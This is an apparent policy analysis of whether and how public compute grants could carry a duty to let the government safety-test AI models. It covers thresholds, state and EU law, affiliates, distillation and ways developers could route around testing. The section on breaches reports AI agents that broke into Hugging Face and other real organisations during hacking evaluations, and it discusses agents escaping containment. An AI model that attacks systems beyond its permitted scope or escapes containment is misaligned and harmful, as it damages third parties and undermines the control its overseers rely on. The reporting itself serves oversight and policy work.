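One objection is that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries to keep each one below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law can already treat linked companies as one, as banking law does with its tests for common control. They add that so few companies are at the frontier that an attempt to cheat would be obvious. That's fairly convincing for a statute, but a compute agreement is a contract and would need its own terms on affiliates, as the Commerce Department's chip subsidies did.

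If dangerous abilities spread to cheaper models, a rule that covers only the biggest spenders will miss many developers of dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this problem, although they think the leading companies would still need special rules. Public compute has a modest advantage here, because a state can attach conditions to a small developer's supercomputer time without passing a law that covers every small developer.

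### Training compute as a measure of danger

The case for compute thresholds is mostly practical. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock et al., 2024) points out that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, so it knows early whether a law will apply. Compute is also easy to measure and hard to manipulate, and models trained with more of it tend to be more capable.

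However, compute is only a rough guide to capability, which is only a rough guide to risk. As algorithms improve, developers can make powerful models with less compute, and a fixed threshold misses them. Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that as computing gets cheaper, the threshold could eventually cover many ordinary models and distract regulators from the dangerous ones.

In addition to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the May 2024 version of SB 1047 covered models that developers could expect to perform as well as a 10²⁶-operation model from 2024. This would have included new models that reached that performance with less compute. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the final version dropped this test and required a training cost above $100 million as well as 10²⁶ operations. That exempted cheaper models, including any dangerous ones.

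Nobody has found a clearly better measure. A law could apply directly to models with dangerous capabilities, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would give developers a reason not to look for those capabilities. The Energy Department's optional safety review has a similar weakness.

A single compute threshold is especially likely to miss small, specialised models. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since rescinded, addressed this by setting a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. Public compute programmes fund a lot of science, so a testing condition would probably need a similar lower threshold.

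### Whom the state and EU laws cover

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations (DLA Piper, 2025). A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's obligations apply only to large developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*.

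Counting affiliates' revenue prevents a company from avoiding large-developer status by putting its AI lab in a small subsidiary. A lab with $20 million in revenue is still a large developer if its parent company earns $2 billion. But counting affiliates toward the threshold doesn't necessarily extend the bill's requirements to them. The bill summary published by CalMatters describes a safety framework that applies to the large developer's own frontier models. If the same company uses 10²⁴ operations to train a small model for designing viruses, the framework doesn't have to cover that model.

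New York's RAISE Act is now very similar. It originally applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). This was close to the trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer. The governor then negotiated amendments that replaced the spending threshold with the $500 million revenue test, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley).

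Companies that only use, license or host other developers' models aren't frontier developers under New York's amended Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The 2025 order on federal sites instead placed its evaluation duty on the data centre's owner or operator, so it could miss a tenant that trained the models. New York's approach would suit a condition on public compute better, because the developer is the one that can hand over the weights.

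The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is one "with systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The definition has no revenue test. Bullock and colleagues explain that the European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute because of its capabilities or impact, and can change the threshold.

| Law | Who has the main duties | Which models count | How it treats modification |
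|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of covered models, whatever their revenue | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in compute | Covers a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and over $10 million |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue, including affiliates | Over 10²⁶ operations | Adds the compute for fine-tuning and other changes to the total |
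| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Nearly the same as SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Adds the compute as SB 53 does, and requires a new report for a substantially modified version |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk, whatever their revenue | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | Generally treats another company as a provider if its changes took over a third of the original compute |

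These laws apply no matter who owned the chips, so their scope is closer to the whole developer than to one model, though they only cover models above a minimum size. The American laws also require much less than a government test. California's and New York's mostly make developers publish their safety practices and report on their models. A developer that accepts broad reporting duties might still refuse to submit the same models for testing.

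### Modified and distilled models

In California and New York, the compute count includes fine-tuning and other modifications as well as the initial training run, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). A developer that uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 3 × 10²⁵ for post-training therefore has a frontier model, since the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. This is true even if the pretraining ran on private chips and the post-training on a public supercomputer. A testing condition could use the same method to decide which models are powerful enough to test. Unless it covered the whole developer, it would also need a rule for deciding which of those models are connected to the public compute.

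It is harder to decide which company a rule should cover when one company modifies another's model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally treat the modifying company as a provider in its own right if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. SB 1047 would have set the threshold at a fixed amount of compute.

If a company used 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune another company's model that had taken 1.2 × 10²⁶ to train, the fine-tuning would fall below the European threshold, which is 4 × 10²⁵ for that model. SB 1047 would have covered the result if the model and the fine-tuning also passed the bill's cost tests. SB 53 is less clear, because the second company's own run is below 10²⁶ operations but the model's total is above it.

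A proportional rule allows more modification as the original model gets bigger, which seems backwards if larger models are more dangerous. Both rules would also miss fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards, which might take a tiny fraction of the original compute and still completely change the result of a safety test. A compute threshold is therefore a poor way to decide when a model needs retesting, though it can be used to decide when someone becomes a regulated developer.

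The amended RAISE Act is more flexible on timing. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. This could cover a small change with large effects, but somebody has to decide what "substantially" means, which Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted to avoid.

Distillation has received less attention. New York's original Act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. Legal summaries seem to disagree on whether the amended version still covers such models. The National Law Review says it does when the company passes the $500 million revenue test, but Davis Wright Tremaine's summary defines a frontier model by training compute alone. SB 1047's final definition of a covered model had no separate rule for distillation, and California's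 SB 53 doesn't appear to have one. A company could therefore distil a large model into a small one that keeps much of its ability but falls below the threshold, so a testing condition would need to name distilled models to cover them.

### Testing agreements with individual companies

The US government began testing AI models under agreements with developers rather than under legislation. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the AI Safety Institute access to "major new models" before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In May 2026, the institute, by then renamed CAISI, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from elsewhere in the government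 can take part.

As worded, the 2024 agreements come fairly close to covering the whole developer, because they apply to a company's major models wherever the company trained them. But the announcement doesn't define "major". A new flagship chatbot surely qualifies, while a small chemistry model might not, even if it is more useful to someone making a weapon. The agreements also depend on companies' cooperation, and neither announcement mentions a penalty for withholding a model.

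The testers have limited resources. By November 2026, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It had also stopped publishing its research. If each test cost $500,000, CAISSI's entire budget would pay for 20. A condition that covered every model from every recipient could easily give it more models than it could examine.

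### The June 2026 order and the voluntary framework

Executive Order 14409 instead starts from what a model can do. The order directs officials to develop a classified process for measuring a model's cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies for the voluntary access period of up to 30 days.

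The framework is still secret, but some details have leaked. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to share models that are nearly ready for release rather than early versions. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that companies at the White House meeting accepted the arrangement, while much of the industry still didn't know the thresholds.

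The framework excludes open models, and the open-project version of the Energy Department's AI project agreement has no safety review, so a team using public compute could publish a model's weights without a safety test under either arrangement. Companies with less advanced systems, including many recipients of public compute, also seem likely to fall outside the framework.

The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing and preclearance probably doesn't forbid a testing condition on public compute. The disclaimer applies only to "this section", so it limits what officials can do under one part of the order, and another part preserves agencies' existing legal powers. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the disclaimer as applying to the whole order. On either reading, an agency would need authority for a testing condition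 from elsewhere.

A developer can avoid a condition on public compute by declining the compute, but it can't opt out of a licensing requirement that way. This difference matters less if the agreement stops the developer from releasing any of its models until the government approves, because that would work much like preclearance for a company that had already accepted the compute. A duty to provide access for a fixed period, with no government veto, would be easier to reconcile with the administration's policy, though the White House might still dislike it and tell agencies not to use such terms.

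Even the voluntary framework may put some pressure on companies to join. Levi and colleagues expect that companies outside it could be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts, cybersecurity help or early access to other companies' models. The government may therefore already be offering benefits in return for testing, though without written terms.

### Proposals and promises at the end of 2026

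Congress might replace some of this with compulsory rules. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before first releasing them and again before deploying substantially modified versions. The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, MeriTalk reports. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before deploying a model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. If the bill became law, a testing condition on public compute would be mostly redundant for the riskiest models, but it could still cover models that fall below the legal threshold or that a company keeps for internal use.

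The bill is in committee, and a new Congress with Democratic majorities takes over in January. Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have stopped states from adding new obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking it to override only weaker state laws. California's and New York's rules on which models and companies count might therefore survive, but people drafting a long-term agreement can't count on those rules staying the same.

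Some of the largest developers have also made company-level promises under a voluntary White House accord. At a meeting on 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor model safety. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These promises fit Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach because they concern how a company works, but they involve auditors hired by the company instead of government testers.

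### Breaches that began during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the breach involved an unreleased OpenAI model and began during an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced hacking. About a week later, Anthropic said its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, Anadolu Agency reported. By September, CBS News had described another Anthropic disclosure as the fourth incident of its kind.

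These cases show that a model can cause harm before its developer releases it, so a duty that starts just before release, such as the Energy Department's safety review, can come too late. The White House framework also seems to favour models that are close to release. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill written in response to the Hugging Face breach, might not have covered that breach, because it applies to systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing".

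The incidents are weaker evidence about which models a condition should cover. If OpenAI had trained the model on public compute, a model-level condition that applied from the start of training would have covered it. A developer-level condition would have covered more models, but if it applied only in the last 30 days before release, it might have taken effect after the harm.

Extra testing might even have made things worse, because the tests gave the models an opportunity to attack someone. A government that requires hacking tests should also require the developer to contain them properly. Containment is especially important if the tests run on a public supercomputer, where an escaped agent could reach other users' work.

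Anthropic's disclosure involved several models, which suggests that its evaluation setup mattered at least as much as any one model's properties. Rules on network access, monitoring and shutdown procedures would apply to all such tests at a company. This supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's point about internal practices, but the evidence is limited to a handful of incidents disclosed by two companies. Other developers may have had similar breaches without noticing.

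CAISSI, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for such incidents in October. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should restrict the systems an agent can reach, allow network connections only to approved addresses, and restart training or tests only when senior leaders accept the risk. They should also report incidents and near misses to the government. A compute agreement could make these practices compulsory for the whole company while limiting government testing to its most powerful models.

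### What a compute condition adds to existing access

Suppose the company with the chemistry model, coding assistant and flagship chatbot already has an agreement with CAISSI. It gives the testers each new version of the chatbot before release. The company then gets time on a public supercomputer to train the chemistry model.

If this company used the public compute for its chemistry model, a model-level condition could give testers access they might not otherwise have. CAISSI can already test the chatbot, but the chemistry model may not count as a "major" model. If the company used the compute for the chatbot instead, the condition would add little to the access testers already have.

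A developer-level condition would also cover the coding assistant and other lesser models, which may not be worth much of CAISSI's time. Its main benefit would be making access to the chatbot a contractual duty. At present, the company could stop cooperating after a dispute, or delay a test until just before launch. Under a compute agreement, it could lose its remaining processor time or owe the government money if it did either. These penalties would matter less to a large developer with plenty of its own compute.

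The agreement could also settle terms that voluntary access leaves vague. It could require the company to show testers its models before it uses them internally, to give testers versions without safeguards, and to have a model tested again after a substantial modification. It could accept a recent CAISI evaluation of the same version as compliance, so the company would face extra work only where the existing arrangement has a gap.

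For a start-up or university group with no testing agreement, a condition on public compute might be the first duty to let the government test a model. The condition would probably give the government more new access to these developers' models than to OpenAI's or Anthropic's, but the models would be less capable. The exceptions would mostly be specialised systems, such as those for biology or chemistry, which a small team can build with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

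## How a developer could divide its work, with a worked example

A developer can use public compute for trial runs and other preparation as well as for training the model it releases. Whether a testing condition covers that model can depend on how the developer divides the work.

### Where research compute goes

The table gives the figures that support Epoch AI's finding that less than half of companies' spending on research compute goes to final training runs (the pretraining and post-training of released models).

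| Company | Period | Spending on research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Year to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Year to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These estimates are rough. Epoch AI based OpenAI's total on press reports about documents investors saw in September 2024, so the last quarter of that year is a projection. The Chinese companies' totals come from their filings, but Epoch AI had to estimate what their training runs cost. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its Hailuo video models.

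The table's figures are also shares of spending, not calculations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments because of failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the calculations than of the spending.

Anthropic's IPO filing is newer but less detailed. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that training, research and internal use accounted for at least $5.9 billion of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026. Anthropic uses one pool of compute for all its work and hasn't said how it divides that pool among training, research and customers.

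There is less evidence on how final training divides between pretraining and post-training. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, when lawmakers first proposed compute thresholds, the standard view was that pretraining took about 99% of a model's training compute. By mid-2025, industry observers put post-training at 10–20%, and many expected that share to grow. Total training compute can also fall from one model to the next, as it did between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, according to Epoch AI.

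Experiments matter because developers use them to work out what to build. Epoch AI points out that if most of a developer's spending goes on exploration, a competitor who learns what worked could copy the result for a fraction of the cost. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model, borrowed from Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If a developer with 55 units of compute for experiments lost 30 of them and kept the same staff, the model implies its progress would slow by about 30%, because (25/55)^0.45 is roughly 0.7. The exponents are assumptions, but it would be surprising if losing more than half of its compute for experiments made little difference to a developer.

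### A developer with 100 units

Suppose a developer needs 100 units of compute to produce a model, where a unit is a fixed number of processor-hours. It uses 55 for experiments, 25 for pretraining, 15 for post-training and 5 for synthetic data. A public grant supplies 30 of the 100 units.

This split is invented, and it probably makes narrow definitions look better than they are, because it gives final training 40% of the compute. With a split like OpenAI's in 2024, final training would take only about 10 units. A 30-unit grant would be about three times that, so even a developer with no interest in avoiding tests would spend most of the grant on something else. Synthetic data may also need more than 5 units. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company will put 20% of all its compute into generating data.

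The example suits a small or medium-sized developer. For a company with MiniMax's budget, 30% of research compute would be worth about $42 million. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, and a public scheme could hardly supply 30% of that.

The developer could use its grant in at least four ways:

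- In the pretraining arrangement, the grant covers all the pretraining and all the synthetic data. The developer does its experiments and post-training on its own chips.
- In the experiments arrangement, the grant covers 30 of the 55 units of experiments, and the developer does everything else privately.
- In the teacher arrangement, the developer spends the grant on a large model that it never releases, with 20 units for pretraining and 10 for post-training. On private chips, this "teacher" writes 5 units of synthetic data, and the developer uses the last 10 units of training to distil a smaller model from it. Only the smaller model goes on sale.
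- In the sister-company arrangement, the developer spends the grant on experiments and gives the results to another company with the same owner. That company generates the synthetic data, then trains and releases the model, all on private chips.

There seems to be no public record of a developer splitting its work to avoid a testing condition on public compute, which isn't surprising when so few of these conditions exist. But the methods a developer could use already exist. Companies train on each other's machines, and SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. Distillation also happens on a large scale. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, a competitor, of copying its Claude models by extracting over 13 million exchanges from them, according to Epoch AI. That case didn't involve a public grant.

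### The same grant under five definitions

The table shows whether a testing condition would cover the *released* model. The first four definitions apply only to the recipient's own models.

| Definition in the contract | Pretraining arrangement | Experiments arrangement | Teacher arrangement | Sister-company arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training: some of the model's pretraining or post-training ran on public compute | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
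| Minimum share: at least half of that training ran on public compute | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Any use: public compute contributed to any stage of the model's development | Covered | Covered | Unclear | Not covered |
| Any use plus derivatives: the same, and any model the recipient makes from a covered one | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Company-wide: every model that the recipient or an affiliate finishes within two years of the grant | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

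The pretraining arrangement is an easy case because 25 of the 40 units of final training ran on public compute. But the testing conditions could still fail to cover the model if the contract doesn't define "final training". The developer could then argue that the term means only the last stage, which was post-training on its own chips.

In the experiments arrangement, the public paid for just as much compute, but none of it went into the run that produced the weights. The developer may have had ordinary reasons for this choice. For example, a shared supercomputer may suit hundreds of short jobs better than one run that occupies thousands of processors for weeks. The any-use definition covers the model because the experiments were part of its development.

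In the teacher arrangement, every definition covers the teacher, but two clearly miss the student. If the duty starts only at release, nobody ever tests the teacher either. If it starts when training ends, testers can examine the teacher and learn a lot about what the student might know, but little about the student's safeguards, which come from its own post-training. Under the any-use definition, the developer would say that the teacher was a separate project, and the state would say that the teacher's outputs were used to build the product. A derivative clause settles the argument by naming distillation.

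The sister company's model falls outside the first four definitions because it isn't the recipient's model. A definition that names derivatives doesn't cover it either, since the sister company trained it from scratch and received only knowledge of what worked. The drafter could change "the recipient's models" to "any model", but the recipient might then have promised to hand over a model it doesn't own.

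Only the company-wide definition covers all four products. It also covers every other model that the developer and its affiliates finish in those two years, including models that did not benefit from the grant.

### Counting the public share

The share used in the minimum-share definition depends on what the contract counts, though the definition seems like a sensible compromise because it ignores trivial uses of public compute. The sister-company arrangement is not in the table because its figures are the same as those for the experiments arrangement.

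| What counts towards the total | Pretraining arrangement | Experiments arrangement | Teacher arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The released model's pretraining and post-training | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | 0 of 40 | 0 of 10 |
| The same plus synthetic data | 30 of 45 (67%) | 0 of 45 | 0 of 15 |
| The same plus any teacher model | 30 of 45 (67%) | 0 of 45 | 30 of 45 (67%) |
| All compute used in development | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

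If the contract counts teacher models, the student in the teacher arrangement passes the 50% mark. If it counts everything, every arrangement comes to 30%, so a 50% minimum covers none of them and a 25% minimum covers them all.

The unit of measurement can also change the answer. Suppose the chips work at 30% of their theoretical speed in pretraining and 10% in post-training, both within the ranges Epoch AI assumes. In the pretraining arrangement, public compute supplies 62.5% of the processor-hours for final training but 83% of the calculations. If the grant had covered only the post-training, those shares would be 37.5% and 17%. Processor-hours are probably the better unit for a contract because a public facility already records them.

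Ball and Ramakrishnan list several other counting problems as objections to legal thresholds based on training compute. They apply to contracts too.

Training runs often fail partway, and the developer restarts from an earlier saved version. Suppose the developer completes its 25 units of pretraining on public chips, finds that the last 10 went wrong, and repeats those 10 on private chips. Of the 40 units that produced the finished weights, 15 were public, or 37.5%. If the failed work counts, the public share is 25 out of 50, or 50%, which just meets the minimum. The state might prefer to count failed work because it paid for it, while the developer could fairly reply that this work isn't in the model. A failed run can still teach the developer something, so it's partly an experiment.

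Synthetic data is hard to count because a developer can use the same data in several models. If 5 public units produce a dataset that goes into three models, the contract could count all 5 units towards each model or divide them among the three. Dividing them would reward a developer for using the data in more models. Data from another company's model is even harder to count, because it was produced on that company's machines and the recipient may not know how much compute it took.

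A model can stop being covered if its training continues after release. If the developer in the pretraining arrangement adds 2 units of private training every month after release, the public share falls to 25 out of 52, or 48%, by the sixth month. The model then no longer meets the minimum, even though it has probably become more capable. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a further problem with models that learn while customers use them. If all the compute that runs such a model counted as training, the total would soon be so large that the public share would be tiny. The simplest solution would be to keep a model and its later versions under the duty permanently once the model qualifies.

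Findings from experiments are the hardest to count. If a funded experiment shows that a data mixture works better, the developer might use that mixture in every model it trains for years. A contract could cover any model that uses a funded finding, but staff may not remember which experiment a finding came from. Patent law largely avoids this problem because using publicly funded knowledge doesn't by itself give the government rights in an invention.

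Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a more extreme version, in which an AI model covered by a law largely automates the discovery of a new algorithm. The developer then uses that algorithm to train a second model with too little compute for the law to cover it, and it isn't clear whether the second model should be covered anyway because of where its design came from. This is becoming less hypothetical. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported that AI collaborated with humans on more than 90% of Anthropic's research work in August 2026. If a public grant had helped train one of those AI systems, a clause covering every model it later helped design could soon cover almost everything the company made.

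### Derivative clauses

A derivative clause extends the safety-testing duty from a funded model to models the recipient makes from it. The drafter has to choose how many generations the clause covers. If it covers only one, a developer can avoid the duty by putting a throwaway model between the funded model and the product. A clause with no limit becomes a company-wide duty in practice, because developers use old models to write training data for new ones. A contract could cover every generation for a few years but exempt models that got less than, say, 5% of their training data from covered models.

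An honest recipient would have to record where its training data came from. Teams in the Energy Department's programme already have to review the datasets and pre-trained models behind anything they deliver, so they might have little extra work. The requirement could be a nuisance for a university group that downloads datasets from many online sources.

Groups that publish their weights can't track what strangers do with them, so the clause should apply only to derivatives that the recipient or its affiliates make. For fine-tuned variants, the recipient could send a short notice and let testers choose which ones to examine, since a compute threshold would miss changes that remove safeguards with little compute.

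### Common-control tests

A common-control test, like the one in the Commerce Department's chip agreements, deals with the sister company by covering firms that share an owner.

Extending the testing duty to all companies under common control could work badly for start-ups. Suppose one venture capital fund controls a chemistry start-up and a robotics start-up. If the chemistry start-up accepts a month of public compute, the robotics start-up's models could come under the duty, even though the two companies have never shared a file. The chemistry start-up also could not make the robotics start-up hand over a model.

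A narrower test could cover an affiliate only if it received weights, data, research results or staff from the recipient. This would spare the robotics company, but somebody would have to prove the transfer, which is hard when engineers can share results in conversation. Ownership is much easier to check. The drafter could use the wide test for companies in the same corporate group and the narrow one for companies that only share an investor.

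A contract also generally binds only the companies that sign it. The funder could ask the parent to sign too, or cut off the recipient's compute if an affiliate refuses a test. A parent with a valuable flagship model might decide a small subsidiary's grant isn't worth signing for.

### Usage records

A public facility's logs may not show why a developer ran a job. The developer could label it an experiment, save the weights and finish training elsewhere. The agreement could require a stated purpose for each large job and a record of any weights copied out of the facility, but neither would show what the developer did with the weights afterwards.

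The minimum-share definition also needs private records, because nobody can calculate a share without the total. A developer might have to disclose records from its own data centres to prove that a model is outside the duty. The company-wide definition needs only an honest list of models, so it is less intrusive in this respect, even though it creates the widest duty.

Large developers can sort their compute by purpose, at least roughly. Soni reported that Anthropic had publicly said about 6% of its research compute went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026. Anthropic counted compute as capability work if it served safety and capability equally. A contract would need similar rules for jobs that are part experiment and part training. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how developers allocate compute and says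 the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

Confidentiality would limit how much the public could check. The research organisation METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted material. A funder could adopt the same arrangement by letting officials or auditors see the records and publishing only the result.

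For a university group, the cost would be mostly staff time. The facility could do much of the logging because the jobs run on its machines, but a group that also rents chips elsewhere would need a second system to log that work.

### Look-back periods

Under a look-back period, the testing duty covers a model if its developer used public compute in, for example, the two years before finishing it, so nobody has to trace particular findings. The contract could make this a presumption, exempting a model if the developer shows that it did not benefit from the grant. That would be fairer to a company with separate teams, but it is nearly impossible to prove that nobody used a finding, and the developer would be assessing its own research history.

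A long period is hardest on recipients that grow or are sold. If a start-up accepts a month of public compute and a large developer buys it a year later, a clause that covers affiliates could extend to the buyer's models. The buyer might offer less for the start-up or abandon the purchase. The contract could exempt models that the buyer had already begun if they used nothing from the start-up, but that would bring back the problem of tracing.

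A developer could also avoid the testing requirement by waiting. If it ran its public experiments in January 2027 and finished the product in February 2029, it would owe no safety testing. Waiting that long would set it back in a field that moves this quickly, so a two-year period might well be long enough to discourage this. A three-month period would be much easier to wait out.

### Anti-avoidance terms

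Tax laws often include a general rule against arrangements whose main purpose is to avoid tax. A compute agreement could similarly treat a model as covered if a main reason for splitting the work was to avoid testing.

Purpose is difficult to prove. A developer that pretrains privately can say that its own chips were faster, cheaper or available that week, and it may be telling the truth. A rule based on purpose would therefore mostly catch companies that wrote down their plans. A rule based on effects would be easier to apply, but it would also catch recipients who divided their work for ordinary reasons.

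A court applying *Pennhurst* might also find a clause against "any arrangement that reduces testing" too vague. The drafter could list examples, such as moving a nearly finished run to an affiliate, and let recipients ask for a ruling before they start. Rulings would help a cautious start-up with no lawyers, provided the funder answered within days, because a wait of several months would waste much of the grant.

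### What a company-wide duty still misses

Even the company-wide definition covers only the recipient and its affiliates. Suppose a company pays for a project at an independent university, the university runs the experiments on a public supercomputer, and the company uses the findings to train its next model. The university is the recipient and the company isn't its affiliate, so the definition doesn't cover the company. The agreement could require members of the project team to accept the duty too. That still wouldn't cover a company that only reads the published paper, and a state that funds open research usually wants companies to read it.

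An engineer who learns what works on a public machine can also take that knowledge to an unrelated company the following week, and a clause that tried to prevent this would harm researchers' careers far more than it would help testers. Outsiders can also distil a model without the developer's permission, as Anthropic says MiniMax did, and the recipient of the public compute can't submit an outsider's model for testing.

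The duty could miss some models inside the company, because a developer might leave an internal model off its list or argue that an unfinished one isn't yet a "model". The developer might also decline the compute if the duty would cost more than the grant is worth.

Finally, a developer can submit the right model for testing but with less thinking time or weaker software around it than its users get. What a model can do depends partly on both. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warns that laws referring to "models" may fit badly if "systems" and "agents" become significant sources of risk. A company could submit a model that gets ten seconds to answer, then sell a version that works for hours with access to other software. The agreement would have to require the company to give testers the most powerful settings and tools available to any user, including its own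 staff.
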